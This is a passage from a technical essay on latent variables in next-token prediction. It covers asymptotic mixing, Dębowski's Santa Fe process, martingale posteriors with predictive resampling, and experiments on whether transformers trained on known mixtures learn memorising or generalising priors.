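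Jackson and colleagues exclude such cases with a condition called asymptotic mixing. It requires that, after enough observation, what happens next is nearly independent of what happens in the distant future. Early events may have permanent effects, as the choice of a coin does, but the process must not keep producing new events with permanent effects. Mixtures of Markov chains satisfy the condition. Jackson and colleagues proved that, under this condition, a mixture meeting both requirements exists and any two such mixtures are equivalent in the long run.

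We can construct this mixture from the tail field, the collection of all events that we could still decide after deleting any finite opening of the sequence. The tail field includes the event that the long-run frequency of heads exceeds 0.6, but not the event that the first toss was heads. Each component of the mixture is the law of the process given which tail events occurred. The static latent is therefore whatever we could still learn from the sequence if we started reading arbitrarily late.

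The equivalence ignores differences that disappear over time. Suppose someone picks one of two biased coins for the first toss and uses a fair coin from then on. A two-component mixture and a one-component mixture both meet the requirements and count as equivalent. By this standard, something that affects only the first page of an endless text is not part of its static latent.

The tail field can also give a finer division than the ergodic decomposition. For example, the cycle 011011011…, started at a random point, has a stationary and ergodic law, because each string's long-run frequency is the same wherever the cycle starts. The ergodic decomposition therefore has one component and treats the point in the cycle as an evolving state. But the tail field separates three components, according to whether the zeros fall at positions 1, 4, 7, …, at 2, 5, 8, …, or at 3, 6, 9, …. The phase is fixed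 relative to these numbered positions, although the next symbol's place in the cycle changes at every step.

### States that switch slowly

Both approaches classify a hidden variable by its behaviour over infinite time. Suppose our low or high state switches with probability 0.001 per token. It will eventually switch, so it is an evolving state, and the law has only one component. But 100 tokens give it only 99 chances to switch, so it stays the same throughout with probability 0.999⁹⁹, or about 91%. For 1,000 tokens the probability is about 37%, and for 10,000 it is less than 1 in 20,000.

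In a text of 100 tokens, this law is hard to tell apart from one whose state never changes. We can generate a text from each law using the same random choices, so that the texts differ only if a switch occurs. The probability of any event therefore differs by at most about 0.094 between the two laws. Someone who sees one text and guesses which of the two equally likely laws produced it will be right at most 55% of the time.

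Given many texts, we could tell a frozen state from a slowly switching one, because the covariance between the first and hundredth tokens is 0.09 if the state is frozen but about 0.074 if it switches slowly.

If we can query a predictor's probabilities, we can distinguish a frozen state from a slowly switching one much faster by using an unusual text, such as twenty zeros followed by five ones. With a frozen state, each zero multiplies the odds in favour of low by 4 and each one divides them by 4, so after the whole text the odds are still about a billion to one, and the probability that the next symbol is a one is 0.20. With slow switching, the odds never get far above 3,000 to one, because the state may always have switched recently. Five ones are then enough to make high more likely than low, and the probability of another one is about 0.58. Two predictors with different kinds of latent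 can therefore agree closely on typical short texts but disagree where the evidence changes direction.

### Text as a description of fixed facts

Dębowski argues that natural language has an extremely large static latent. He imagines picking a random book from a library. We can tell from the frequencies of words such as "bijection" and "fossil" whether it is about mathematics or palaeontology. If the book continued forever on the same topic, these frequencies would converge to limits that differ from book to book, so the process would be nonergodic. He calls a process strongly nonergodic if a full description of the topic requires infinitely many independent yes-or-no facts, each equally likely to be true or false. A reader must also be able to infer any one of these facts from a long enough stretch of text, wherever it begins.

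Dębowski's simplest model of such a text is the Santa Fe process. Each token is a pair consisting of the number k of a fact and its value, 0 or 1. Fair coin tosses determine all the values before the text begins. The text could start (3, 1), (1, 0), (3, 1), (2, 0), and it could then never contain (3, 0). In *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, Dębowski (2025) calls the list of values the "knowledge" and the sequence of fact numbers the "narration". The knowledge is a static latent because it stays fixed while the narration moves from fact to fact.

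In the basic version, each fact number is drawn independently, and number k has probability proportional to k^(−α) for some α greater than 1. The process is then exchangeable, so the order of the tokens does not affect their probability. The number of facts that one can infer from n tokens grows like n^(1/α). If α is 2, a text that is 100 times longer conveys about 10 times as many facts. For a coin with an unknown bias, the number of binary digits of the bias that one can infer grows only like the logarithm of n. New facts keep appearing in the Santa Fe process, but they make up an ever smaller share of the tokens. Unlike the endless supply of new coins, they therefore do not prevent an observer from learning to forecast almost as well as someone who knows all the facts.

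Dębowski (2011), in *Excess entropy in natural language*, gives reasons to think that real texts are similar. They repeatedly and mostly consistently describe an unlimited store of independent facts, because people need repetition to remember knowledge and pass it on. A reader who knows the language can also work out these facts from enough text, starting at any point. He acknowledges that nobody has identified the independent facts in actual texts. He also distinguishes facts that never change, such as mathematical constants, from facts about things that evolve, such as culture and geography.

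The process is nonergodic because its facts never change. In *Mixing, Ergodic, and Nonergodic Processes with Rapidly Growing Information between Blocks* (2011), Dębowski lets each fact flip with a small probability at every step. Widely separated stretches of text then become nearly independent, so the process is ergodic and has no static latent. But if rarely mentioned facts flip rarely enough, the mutual information between adjacent blocks of n tokens (how much knowing one block helps predict the next) grows like n^(1/α) with or without flipping, and with the same constant in front. We therefore cannot use this growth to tell whether the facts are fixed or change slowly.

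The empirical evidence is also indirect. Dębowski proved that in a strongly nonergodic process over a finite alphabet, the number of inferable facts cannot grow substantially faster than the number of distinct word-like strings that a certain compression algorithm detects. In 35 plays by Shakespeare, the number of these strings grew in steps, roughly like a power of the text's length. It did not grow this way after Dębowski shuffled the characters, and it would stay bounded for any mixture of Markov chains of a fixed order over a finite alphabet. This is evidence that the plays do not come from such a mixture. But the theorem gives only an upper bound on the number of facts, so many word-like strings do not imply many facts, and Dębowski calls the conclusion a weak inductive inference.

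A single text, even an endless one, cannot show whether the process that produced it is ergodic. Its string frequencies always define an ergodic law, because they describe only the component that generated it. Dębowski (2021), in *A Refutation of Finite-State Language Models through Zipf's Law for Factual Knowledge*, therefore distinguishes the probabilities in a language user's mind from the frequencies in everything that person goes on to say. The probabilities are nonergodic because they allow for many possible states of the world. A next-token predictor is like the language user in that its law covers all the texts it might produce, so we can ask whether the long-run frequencies would differ between those texts.

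### Whether documents are stationary

*Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) describes the usual assumption that human language is stationary, so that the next word depends on the preceding words and not on its position. The assumption cannot hold for finished texts followed by an infinite run of end symbols, because an end symbol becomes more likely at later positions. It also fails over decades, as words enter the language or change their meaning. *Unsupervised Language Acquisition* gives the example of "spam" coming to mean bulk email.

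Even the body of a document is not stationary. Verma, Tomlin and Klein (2023), in *Revisiting Entropy Rate Constancy in Text*, measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability, over the first 500 words of news articles in two English collections and one Arabic collection. Under a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, average surprisal tended to rise with position in all three collections. If articles were stationary, the average would be the same at every position from the third word on, because a word's surprisal under this model depends only on that word and the two before it.

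The same study shows why the choice of predictor matters in such a test. When measured with GPT-2, which uses the whole preceding text, surprisal fell sharply at the start of the articles. This drop is compatible with stationarity, because a predictor with more context can make better predictions even if the law is the same everywhere.

Simple word counts also depend on position. *Stories in Action* describes a computational study in which articles and prepositions were most common early in stories, where they help set the scene, while pronouns and auxiliary verbs became more common as the plot developed. In *Songs tell a story*, Alberhasky and Durkee (2024) found a similar pattern in the lyrics of 12,280 songs.

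Stationary processes can produce other regularities that look like violations of stationarity. Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues (2025), in *The Harmonic Structure of Information Contours*, found that surprisal rises and falls periodically in texts in six languages. The pattern was especially clear when they measured position within elementary discourse units, which are roughly clause-length. A stationary law can produce these waves if position within the clause is a state that changes as the text proceeds. Stationarity fails only when the probabilities depend on the distance from the start of the document.

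We can restore approximate stationarity by starting to read at a random point. In a document of 10,000 tokens, a window of 100 tokens has 9,901 possible starting points. Shifting all of them one token to the right replaces only one of them, so it changes the probability of any event by at most about 0.0001. How far the story has progressed then becomes a hidden variable. It changes over the document but barely changes within 100 tokens, so a predictor that sees only the window could treat it as a static latent with little loss.

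## Martingale predictions and martingale posteriors

A next-token predictor comes with a rule for predicting the next symbol but no prior, so we have to work out from the rule whether there is a latent and how uncertain the predictor is about it. Some Bayesian statisticians deliberately start from predictions too, and use martingales to derive the posterior distribution of a latent from them. A claim about martingales that holds for every predictor is easily confused here with one that suits only exchangeable data.

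### Exchangeability from next-symbol predictions

Fortini and Petrone give two conditions on a predictor that are together equivalent to exchangeability:

- **Order condition:** the prediction depends on how often each symbol has occurred, but not on the order of the past symbols.
- **Swap condition:** after any past, the next two symbols are as likely to be y and then z as z and then y.

The swap condition is the equation

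P(y | past) · P(z | past, y) = P(z | past) · P(y | past, z)

The swap condition covers only the next two symbols, but this is enough because repeated swaps of neighbours can produce any reordering. Each swap leaves the probability of the string through the swapped pair unchanged, by the swap condition, and leaves all later predictions unchanged, by the order condition.

The rule (r + 1)/(r + s + 2) has an exchangeable law and meets both conditions, but neither condition alone guarantees exchangeability. Suppose we toss a fair coin and then a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. The predictions ignore the past, so they meet the order condition, but the law is not exchangeable because tails-heads has probability 0.45 and heads-tails has probability 0.05.

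For the opposite case, Berti, Pratelli and Rigo (2004), in *Limit theorems for a class of identically distributed random variables*, describe a Pólya urn in which the number of added balls changes from draw to draw. Suppose the urn starts with one white and one red ball, and we add one ball of the drawn colour after the first draw and two after the second. If the first ball is white, the probability that the next two are white then red is 2/3 · 1/5 = 2/15, and the probability that they are red then white is also 1/3 · 2/5 = 2/15. The swap condition holds here and after every other past. But the chance of white on the third draw is 2/5 after white-red and 3/5 after red-white, because the second draw adds more balls than the first.

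According to *Exchangeable Processes*, a stationary process is exchangeable if and only if its predictions depend only on the frequencies of past events, not their order.

### A fixed event and a moving one

A martingale is a sequence of random numbers whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals its current value. For example, the amount of money a gambler has after each bet is a martingale if all the bets are fair.

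Take one fixed future event, such as "the 100th word of this text is 'lamp'". A predictor's law gives this event a probability after each word, and these probabilities form a martingale, because averaging over the possible next words y gives

Σ P(y | past) · P(event | past, y) = P(event | past)

This follows from the law of total probability, so it holds for every probability distribution over sequences. Every autoregressive model, meaning one that generates text token by token from its own next-token probabilities, therefore passes this test, even if it is untrained and its weights are random.

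The other claim concerns the probability that the *next* symbol is a 1, which refers to a different position each time the sequence grows. On average, the prediction we make after seeing one more symbol equals the probability we now give to a 1 two positions ahead. The next-symbol probabilities are therefore a martingale only if, given the past, a 1 is equally likely one and two positions ahead. If this holds for every symbol after every past, then all future observations have the same predictive distribution given the past, and the sequence is called conditionally identically distributed (c.i.d.).

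A Markov chain can fail to be c.i.d. without violating Bayes' rule. Suppose we know that a chain on 0 and 1 switches symbols with probability 0.9 at each step, and the current symbol is 0. The next symbol is 1 with probability 0.9, and the one after that is 1 with probability 0.9 · 0.1 + 0.1 · 0.9 = 0.18. These probabilities differ, so the sequence is not c.i.d. We already know the transition matrix, so there is nothing to infer, and the predicted probabilities are exactly right.

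The probability of the fixed event that the symbol two positions ahead is a 1 satisfies the martingale condition. It is now 0.18. After the next symbol, it will be 0.1 if that symbol is a 1 and 0.9 if it is a 0. The next symbol is a 1 with probability 0.9, so the expected value is 0.9 · 0.1 + 0.1 · 0.9 = 0.18.

Text behaves like this chain. Another "the" is very unlikely right after "the", but much more likely two or three words later. A language model that has learned any grammar must therefore violate the c.i.d. property on ordinary text. It is reasonable to require the property only when the order of the data should not matter, for example when a prompt lists repeated tosses of one coin.

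### Exchangeable only in the limit

The swap condition implies that a sequence is c.i.d., because summing both sides of its equation over z shows that y has the same probability at the next position as at the one after. Every exchangeable sequence meets the swap condition, so every exchangeable sequence is c.i.d. The urn with changing additions also meets it, so it is c.i.d. even though it is not exchangeable.

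Berti and colleagues proved that the part of a c.i.d. sequence after position n approaches exchangeability as n grows, though the early part can be quite different. They also proved that the symbol frequencies and the predictions converge to the same random limit.

Another of their constructions shows that c.i.d. predictions do not guarantee that the whole sequence is a mixture of independent draws. Someone tosses a fair coin and records the results, but at a random moment, chosen independently of the tosses, the record freezes and repeats its latest symbol forever. Suppose the latest symbol is a 1 and, given what we have seen, the probability that the record has already frozen is q. The probability of a 1 is then q + (1 − q)/2 at every future position, so the sequence is c.i.d. Yet whether the record has frozen is a hidden variable that changes partway through.

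Either of two further conditions makes a c.i.d. sequence exchangeable. Berti and colleagues showed that a sequence is exchangeable if it remains c.i.d. after every reordering of finitely many positions. Olav Kallenberg proved in 1988 that a sequence is exchangeable if and only if it is stationary and c.i.d. This follows from the result about the limit. If the sequence is stationary, the part after position n has the same distribution for every n. That distribution approaches an exchangeable one as n grows, so it must already be exchangeable. The urn is not stationary, because the first two balls are both white with probability 1/3, but the second and third are both white with probability 11/30.

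Kallenberg's theorem also implies that a stationary law cannot be c.i.d. if word order matters. Stationarity is a fair approximation for a passage from the middle of a long document, so requiring the words there to be c.i.d. amounts to requiring them to be exchangeable.

### Martingales along the rows

For Markov exchangeable data, a better requirement is that the predictions form a martingale along each row of the successor array, from one visit to a state to the next. In a mixture of recurrent Markov chains, the probability that y follows a visit to x is the same at every visit, given the transition matrix. The predictor's probability of y at any visit to x is therefore its posterior mean for the matrix entry p(x, y). Posterior means of a fixed quantity form a martingale, so these predictions do too, even if the rows are dependent and the moves between two visits to x provide information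 about p(x, y).

Add-one smoothing applied separately for each current symbol gives an example. After 001010, the probability of a 1 is 3/5 at the next position and 0.35 at the one after, so the sequence is not c.i.d. But the probability of a 1 right after the next 0 will be 4/6 if the sequence goes to 1 now, and 3/6 if it goes to 0. The average is 3/5 · 4/6 + 2/5 · 3/6 = 3/5, the same as the current probability. The known chain that switches with probability 0.9 also has this property, because its prediction after a 0 never changes.

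In a text, we can compare the prediction after "the" with the average prediction after the next "the" in the predictor's own continuations. Suppose Marta is in the kitchen and the predictor gives "kitchen" a probability of 0.3 after "the". If she may go to the cellar before the next "the", the average probability of "kitchen" after that "the" might be only 0.2. Such a drop would rule out a mixture of Markov chains with words as their states, and we would expect it if the predictor is tracking where she is.

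### Doob's theorem and predictive resampling

Fong, Holmes and Walker (2022), in *Martingale posterior distributions*, argue that all uncertainty about a latent comes from observations we have not made. If we could see the complete sequence, we could compute the latent from it, as in de Finetti's theorem. Draper and Guo (2023), in *Contribution to the discussion of "Martingale posterior distributions"*, trace this idea to a 1922 paper by Ronald Fisher.

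A theorem that Joseph Doob published in 1949 turns the idea into a way of finding a posterior. Suppose we have a prior, a component law for each value of the latent θ, and some data. We could draw θ directly from the posterior, or we could simulate the entire future from the posterior predictive distribution and compute θ from the completed sequence. Doob's theorem implies that both methods give θ the same distribution.

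The proof relies on θ staying fixed as simulated symbols arrive. If θ has a finite mean, its posterior mean is therefore a martingale and converges. The theorem also assumes that different values of θ give different component laws, so the infinite sequence determines which component produced it, and the limit is θ.

The second method never uses the prior directly, only the predictions. Fong and colleagues therefore apply it to any suitable predictor, whether or not its predictions come from a prior. They call it predictive resampling:

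1. Predict the next symbol from the observed sequence.
2. Sample a symbol from this prediction.
3. Append it to the sequence as if it were data.
4. Repeat until the sequence is very long.
5. Compute the latent from the completed sequence.

Each run gives one value of the latent, and the values from many runs on the same observed data form a distribution called the martingale posterior. If the predictions come from a prior by Bayes' rule, this is the ordinary posterior. In one example, Fong and colleagues drew ten observations from a normal distribution with mean 2 and variance 1, and used a standard normal prior for the mean. The exact posterior had mean 1.84 and standard deviation 0.30. They then simulated 1,000 further observations in each run. The estimate of the mean settled on a different value each time, and the distribution of these values matched the posterior almost exactly.

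We can check the method by hand with the rule (r + 1)/(r + s + 2), after 5 ones and 27 zeros. The first simulated symbol is a one with probability 6/34. If it is a one, the next is a one with probability 7/35, and otherwise with probability 6/35. The probability of any particular continuation with j ones and k zeros is

[6 · 7 ⋯ (5 + j)] · [28 · 29 ⋯ (27 + k)] / [34 · 35 ⋯ (33 + j + k)]

This is the average of pʲ(1 − p)ᵏ when p has a Beta(6, 28) distribution. The continuations therefore behave as if we had drawn p from Beta(6, 28) and then repeatedly tossed a coin with that bias, and their share of ones converges to p. Predictive resampling thus gives the posterior without using the uniform prior or Bayes' rule.

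The continuations have to be long, though. If we stop after m simulated symbols and use the final prediction as our estimate of p, its average over many runs is 6/34 for every m, but its spread depends on m:

| Simulated symbols | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.011 |
| 34 | 0.046 |
| 100 | 0.056 |
| 1,000 | 0.063 |
| no limit | 0.064 |

Short continuations make the predictor look more certain than it is, because part of its uncertainty would only resolve later.

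Appending each simulated symbol to the sequence is also essential. If we kept sampling with the initial probability of 6/34, every long continuation would have the same share of ones, and there would seem to be no uncertainty. The uncertainty appears only because the predictor updates its probability after each simulated symbol, as it would after an observed one.

In Fong and colleagues' simplest example, the observed data themselves serve as the predictor. One draws a value from the data at random, adds a copy to the data, and repeats. This is equivalent to the Bayesian bootstrap. With 5 ones and 27 zeros, it gives a Beta(5, 27) distribution, slightly different from Beta(6, 28). The method can never produce a value missing from the data, so a language model of this kind would never use a new word.

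### What a single prediction leaves out

The next-symbol probability equals the posterior mean of p but doesn't determine the rest of the posterior. *Martingale Posterior Predictive Coherence* (Polson and Zantedeschi, 2026) compares two posteriors for the probability that a component fails. The first puts all its mass on 0.1, and the second puts half on 0.01 and half on 0.19. The probability that the next outcome is a failure is 0.1 under both, but the probability of four failures in a row is 0.0001 under the first and about 0.00065 under the second.

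The probability of k ones in a row is the posterior average of pᵏ, so each extra symbol gives one more moment of the posterior. Polson and Zantedeschi prove that the probabilities of runs of all lengths determine the posterior. A long continuation shows the posterior more directly. Under the first posterior, the share of failures always converges to 0.1. Under the second, it converges to 0.01 in half of the continuations and to 0.19 in the other half.

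We can also see the difference in how the predictions react to new data. After one more failure, the predicted probability of another stays at 0.1 under the first posterior and rises to 0.181 under the second. For exchangeable zeros and ones, the posterior variance is

P(1 | past) · [P(1 | past, 1) − P(1 | past)]

For our urn this is 6/34 · (7/35 − 6/34), or about 0.00415, which is the variance of Beta(6, 28). A predictor's uncertainty about the latent is therefore reflected in how much the next observation would change its prediction. Fortini and Petrone give an approximation for long c.i.d. sequences, under some conditions on the updates. If the nth observation typically moves the prediction by about c/n, the posterior standard deviation after n observations is about c/√n. They warn that a predictor that never updates has no posterior uncertainty, even though it has learned nothing.

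Polson and Zantedeschi present their result as a gap in the martingale approach, because the martingale condition alone constrains only the posterior mean. But predictive resampling uses a complete prediction rule, which gives a probability after every possible past, including simulated ones. This rule fixes the whole law of the sequence and therefore the distribution of the limit. In practice, we have to query a predictor along many continuations because we cannot read its posterior from one output.

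Continuations can also identify latents other than the frequency of a symbol. In the earlier example, a hidden state switches between low and high, either slowly or fast. If we generate long continuations from the symbols 00, the share of ones converges to one half in all of them. But the share of neighbouring symbols that are equal converges to 0.644 in 64% of the runs and to 0.356 in the rest, and these proportions of runs match the posterior probabilities of the slow and fast versions. Long continuations thus recover the static latent, provided that we compute a quantity that differs between the components, but they average out the current state, low or high.

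Fong and colleagues developed their method only for data that are independent given the latent variable. Blake Moya and Stephen Walker wrote about martingale posteriors for time series in *Statistical Science*'s *Special Issue on Contemporary Bayesian Prediction* (2025). Because the method needs only predictions, researchers have also tried it on trained networks such as TabPFN, a transformer for tabular data.

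### Objections

Fong and colleagues presented their paper to the Royal Statistical Society in December 2022. In the published discussion, David Rossell objected that the method is not free of priors (Rossell, in *Discussion of Martingale Posterior Distributions*). Dividing the martingale posterior by the likelihood gives an implied prior, which can depend on the data. In an example with 100 tosses of a fair coin, the implied prior put little weight near the true value of one half. In his view, beliefs therefore no longer update coherently.

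Fong and colleagues accepted this drawback in their paper. They replace coherent updating with two requirements on the predictions. The predictions must converge during resampling, and their limit must equal the current prediction on average, so that simulating data adds no information. A c.i.d. sequence meets both requirements.

Rossell's objection does not apply to exchangeable predictors, because their implied prior is the mixing measure regardless of the data. For example, the rule (r + 1)/(r + s + 2) always implies a uniform prior. His calculation can therefore be used to test a trained predictor. If different prompts imply different priors over the same latent variable, the predictor's law is not exchangeable, and talking about "its prior" is misleading.

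Rossell also doubted that the method saves computation, because each simulated dataset requires its own estimate of the latent. Holmes and Walker (2023), in *Statistical inference with exchangeability and martingales*, argue that it is often much faster than the usual way of sampling from a posterior, because all the runs can proceed in parallel. Which of them is right depends on the predictor. With a large language model, every run must generate a long text, but there is usually no explicit posterior to sample from instead.

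A deeper problem is that some uncertainty may remain even after infinitely many observations. Rossell's example is a regression that gains new parameters as the data grow. Holmes and Walker's definition of the complete data as whatever would settle the question if we observed it partly answers this. But no continuation would settle some questions, such as what follows "zygote" in a document that never uses the word. Predictive resampling can recover a latent variable only if the infinite sequence would reveal it.

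Another objection is that a c.i.d. predictor may give different answers, as our urn does, when we rearrange observations that have no natural order. Fong and colleagues suggest averaging the predictions over, say, ten random orders. Catalano, Fasano and Rebaudo, in *A discussion of “Martingale posterior distributions” by Fong, Holmes and Walker*, would prefer predictors that ignore order at every sample size, and suggest relaxing the martingale condition to allow more such predictors.

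The two aims can conflict. Suppose we average our urn's predictions over all orders at every step. The chance of white is then 2/3 after one white ball, 4/5 after two whites, and 1/2 after one ball of each colour. After one white ball, the expected next prediction is 2/3 · 4/5 + 1/3 · 1/2 = 0.7 instead of 2/3. The averaged predictions therefore satisfy the order condition but are no longer a martingale.

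### Predictions that are almost martingales

Battiston and Cappello (2025), in *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales*, relax the martingale condition. After n observations, they compare the prediction for the next observation with the prediction for the one after it, and let ξₙ be a bound on the largest gap between the probabilities that the two predictions give to the same event. A c.i.d. sequence has ξₙ = 0 for every n. They prove that if the sum ξ₀ + ξ₁ + ξ₂ + ⋯ has a finite expected value, the predictions still converge to a random limit and the sequence still becomes exchangeable as it goes on, so one can use predictive resampling.

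The expected value of the limit no longer has to equal the current prediction. But if the bounds are fixed numbers, the two can differ by at most the sum of the remaining bounds, ξₙ + ξₙ₊₁ + ⋯, which shrinks to zero as the data grow. Bounds proportional to 1/n² satisfy the condition, but bounds proportional to 1/n don't, because the sum of 1/n is infinite.

Several familiar methods satisfy the weaker condition. One predicts each new number from a normal distribution with the mean and variance of the numbers so far. The prediction for the number after next is then a blend of normal distributions, which is not exactly normal, so the sequence is not c.i.d. *Limit theorems for almost conditionally identically distributed random variables* (Battiston and Cappello, 2026) shows that the gap between the two predictions is at most a constant divided by (n + 1)². The condition also covers repeated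 measurements of one unknown quantity with an instrument whose noise level drifts but gradually settles. The paper weakens the condition further, requiring only that the sum be finite with probability one, and proves that the long-run frequencies converge.

The theorem requires the deviations to have a finite sum, so it is not enough for each one to be small. Our slowly switching state, for example, changes with probability 0.001 per token and emits a 1 with probability 0.2 or 0.8. The predictions for the next symbol and the one after it never differ by more than 0.0006. Over 100 tokens these differences add up to at most 0.06, and a test on short sequences could easily miss them. But they do not shrink as the sequence grows, so their sum is infinite and the theorem does not apply. The law is stationary but not exchangeable, so it never becomes exchangeable, and the predictions keep following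 the state as it switches.

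## Recovering the latent from transformers trained on known mixtures

Predictive resampling, which computes the latent from long simulated continuations, gives a posterior even for a predictor without a prior. Usually we have nothing to compare this posterior with. But if we train the predictor on data from a mixture we chose, we can calculate an ideal predictor's posterior and compare the two.

### Why training leads to the posterior predictive

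Aswadi and colleagues call a transformer Bayes-filtered if its training sequences come from a process that first draws a latent task, such as the bias of a coin, from a prior and then generates a whole sequence from that task. The transformer receives only the symbols in the sequence.

Suppose the coins' biases have a uniform prior, and consider only the training sequences that begin with a 1. Coins that favour ones produce more than their share of these sequences, so two thirds of them continue with another 1. If a predictor gives this continuation probability q, its average loss is −(2/3) log q − (1/3) log(1 − q), which is lowest when q = 2/3. This is the posterior predictive probability, although nobody has computed a posterior. Considering only sequences with a given past has the same effect as applying Bayes' rule.

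The argument works for every past, because the average loss is lowest when the predictions match the distribution of the data. For data from a mixture, that prediction is the posterior predictive. In *TabMGP*, Ng, Fong and colleagues (2026) trace this to Aitchison (1975), who showed that no other prediction is closer, on average over the prior and the data, to the distribution of the component that generated the data.

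In earlier regression experiments, transformers were trained with squared error, which fits only the mean of the posterior predictive distribution. Generating continuations requires the whole distribution, so Aswadi and colleagues divided the range from −10 to 10 into 256 bins and trained their regression transformers to predict the bin.

A transformer reaches the optimum only with unlimited data, enough capacity and perfect optimisation. The average loss also weights each past by how often it occurs in training, so it barely constrains predictions after very rare ones.

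### Counting symbols, then transitions

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained small two-layer transformers on Markov chains, mostly with two or three states. Each sequence had its own transition matrix, with each row drawn independently from a uniform prior. The ideal predictions are then almost exactly those of add-one smoothing, applied separately to the transitions from each symbol. They differ slightly because the first symbol came from the chain's long-run distribution, so it carries some information about the matrix.

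The transformers reached this rule in stages. At first they gave every symbol the same probability, and then they predicted from the symbol frequencies in the context, ignoring the order. After a long plateau, the loss fell suddenly and the predictions began to follow the transition counts. After 001010, the probability that the next symbol is 1 is 1/2 under the first rule, about 1/3 under the second and 3/5 under the third. Predicting from transition counts corresponds to a Markov exchangeable law, as in the training data. Predicting from frequencies corresponds to an exchangeable law, which has a stronger symmetry than the training data had.

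Edelman and colleagues also looked at how the trained networks count. At each position, the first layer attends to the previous symbol, and the second layer attends to the positions right after earlier occurrences of the current symbol. The symbols at those positions are the entries of one row of the successor array. Single-layer transformers never reached this stage.

Learning the frequency rule seems to delay learning the better one. Edelman and colleagues found that transformers learned much faster when trained on chains whose symbol frequencies gave no useful information, even when tested on the original chains. When each symbol depended on the previous two, the transformers went through an additional stage, counting single symbols, then pairs, then triples.

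*Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that this work assumed unlimited data and did not examine what happens when the prior changes. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024), Park, Lubana and colleagues studied a more limited prior. They drew between 4 and 2,048 transition matrices on ten states before training, and generated each training sequence from one of these matrices.

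Aswadi and colleagues distinguish two priors that a predictor could use. The memorising prior puts all its weight on the tasks in the training list, and the generalising prior is the continuous distribution from which the researchers drew that list. The memorising prior is correct for the training data, but a predictor that uses it does badly on tasks outside the list.

Park and colleagues found that four rules, alone or blended, accounted for their transformers' predictions. Each rule combines one of the two priors with either symbol frequencies or transition counts. With enough training, the transformers used transition counts rather than symbol frequencies. They used the memorising prior when the list had few chains and the generalising prior when it had many.

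A transformer trained on 64 chains first used the generalising prior with symbol frequencies, then replaced the frequencies with transition counts. After about 1,000 training steps, it gradually shifted to the memorising prior, and its predictions for new chains got worse. This rise and fall in performance on new chains is called transient generalisation.

The order of the stages and the number of chains needed depended on the set-up. With 128 chains and a different way of encoding positions, the transformer used the memorising prior with symbol frequencies for a long time before it used transition counts. When Park and colleagues made the network four times as wide, the generalising rule with transition counts appeared only with 1,024 chains or more, 16 times as many as the narrower network needed. With two states instead of ten, even 2,048 chains were too few for this rule to become dominant.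 So the prior a transformer ends up with depends on its size and training time as well as on the data.

### Three families of tasks

These experiments compared only predictions, which can agree even when the posteriors differ. Aswadi and colleagues give an example from regression with two inputs, y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ plus noise. After one observation, x = (1, 1) and y = 1, a normal prior and a prior with a spike at zero both give a posterior mean of (0.5, 0.5) for the coefficients, so both predict zero on average for the new input (1, −1). But the predictive distribution has one peak under the normal prior and two under the spike prior, a difference that a test based on average predictions would not detect.

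They therefore used predictive resampling to compare the posteriors themselves. In their first test, the latent was a coin's bias with a uniform prior. They gave the trained transformer 32 tosses and generated 1,000 continuations of 450 tosses each. For 5 ones and 27 zeros, the resulting distribution closely followed Beta(6, 28), and continuations from an empty prompt closely followed the uniform prior. For an ideal predictor, stopping after 450 tosses would reduce the standard deviation of the estimated bias only from 0.064 to 0.062.

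The main experiments used three families of tasks:

| | Balls and urns | Linear regression | Markov chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent | Proportions of 12 colours | 8 regression coefficients | 10 × 10 transition matrix |
| Generalising prior | Uniform over all proportions | Independent standard normals | Each row uniform and independent |
| Training sequence | 255 draws | 64 input-response pairs | 1,024 symbols |
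| Number of training tasks | 1 to 4,096 | 1 to 65,536 | 4 to 2,048 |
| Prompt | 16 draws | 8 pairs | 8 symbols |
| Simulated continuation | 239 draws | 56 pairs | 400 symbols |
| Latent computed from | Colour frequencies | Least-squares fit | Smoothed transition counts |

In the regression family, each response is the sum of eight inputs, each multiplied by its coefficient, plus noise with variance 0.25. The transformer predicts only responses, so Aswadi and colleagues drew the inputs of each continuation from a standard normal distribution. They trained a separate transformer for each number of training tasks. Some prompts came from tasks on the training list and others from tasks newly drawn from the generalising prior.

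For every prompt, they calculated one reference posterior from the memorising prior and another from the generalising prior. They then measured how far the continuations' distribution was from each, using the squared energy distance:

2E‖U − V‖ − E‖U − U′‖ − E‖V − V′‖

Here U and U′ are independent latents computed from continuations, V and V′ are independent draws from the reference posterior, and E denotes an average. The first term is large when the two distributions are far apart. Subtracting the spread within each distribution makes the result zero when they are the same. The second measure is the distance between the two distributions' projections onto a random direction, averaged over 100 such directions.

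They also compared predictions directly, using the mean squared difference between average predictions for regression and a symmetric version of the divergence between next-symbol distributions for the other two families.

### What the continuations revealed

Transformers trained on few tasks had the memorising prior. With eight urns, eight regression tasks or four Markov chains, their continuations from an empty prompt reproduced the list of training tasks. After a prompt from a training task, their continuations matched the memorising posterior. For urns and Markov chains, the results were similar after prompts from new tasks. A transformer trained on eight urns thus continues a sample from a ninth urn as if the sample had come from one of the eight.

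As the number of tasks grew, the posteriors in all three families moved from the memorising reference towards the generalising one, even though the memorising prior remained correct for the training data. The change was less clear in the priors, because a long list of tasks looks much like the continuous distribution they came from. The two references are easier to tell apart after a prompt, because the memorising posterior can put weight only on the listed tasks that fit the prompt.

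Transient generalisation also appeared, with 32 tasks for urns and regression and 8 for Markov chains. Early in training the posteriors were close to the generalising reference, and later they moved to the memorising one. Aswadi and colleagues chose these task counts because the effect was most pronounced with them, and trained each transformer from a single random seed. The results therefore show that the effect occurs in the latent as well as in the predictions, but not how common it is.

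For urns, the energy distance showed the transformers changing from memorising to generalising as the number of tasks varied. The prediction measure showed no such change on the same prompts. It averages over the first 16 positions, where the transformers stay closer to the memorising predictor.

In each of these cases, the two references have the same kind of latent. Both are mixtures of independent draws for the urns and mixtures of Markov chains for the chains. They differ only in the mixing measure, which the representation theorems do not specify. The experiments can therefore show which mixing measure a transformer has, but only if its law is a mixture of the right kind.

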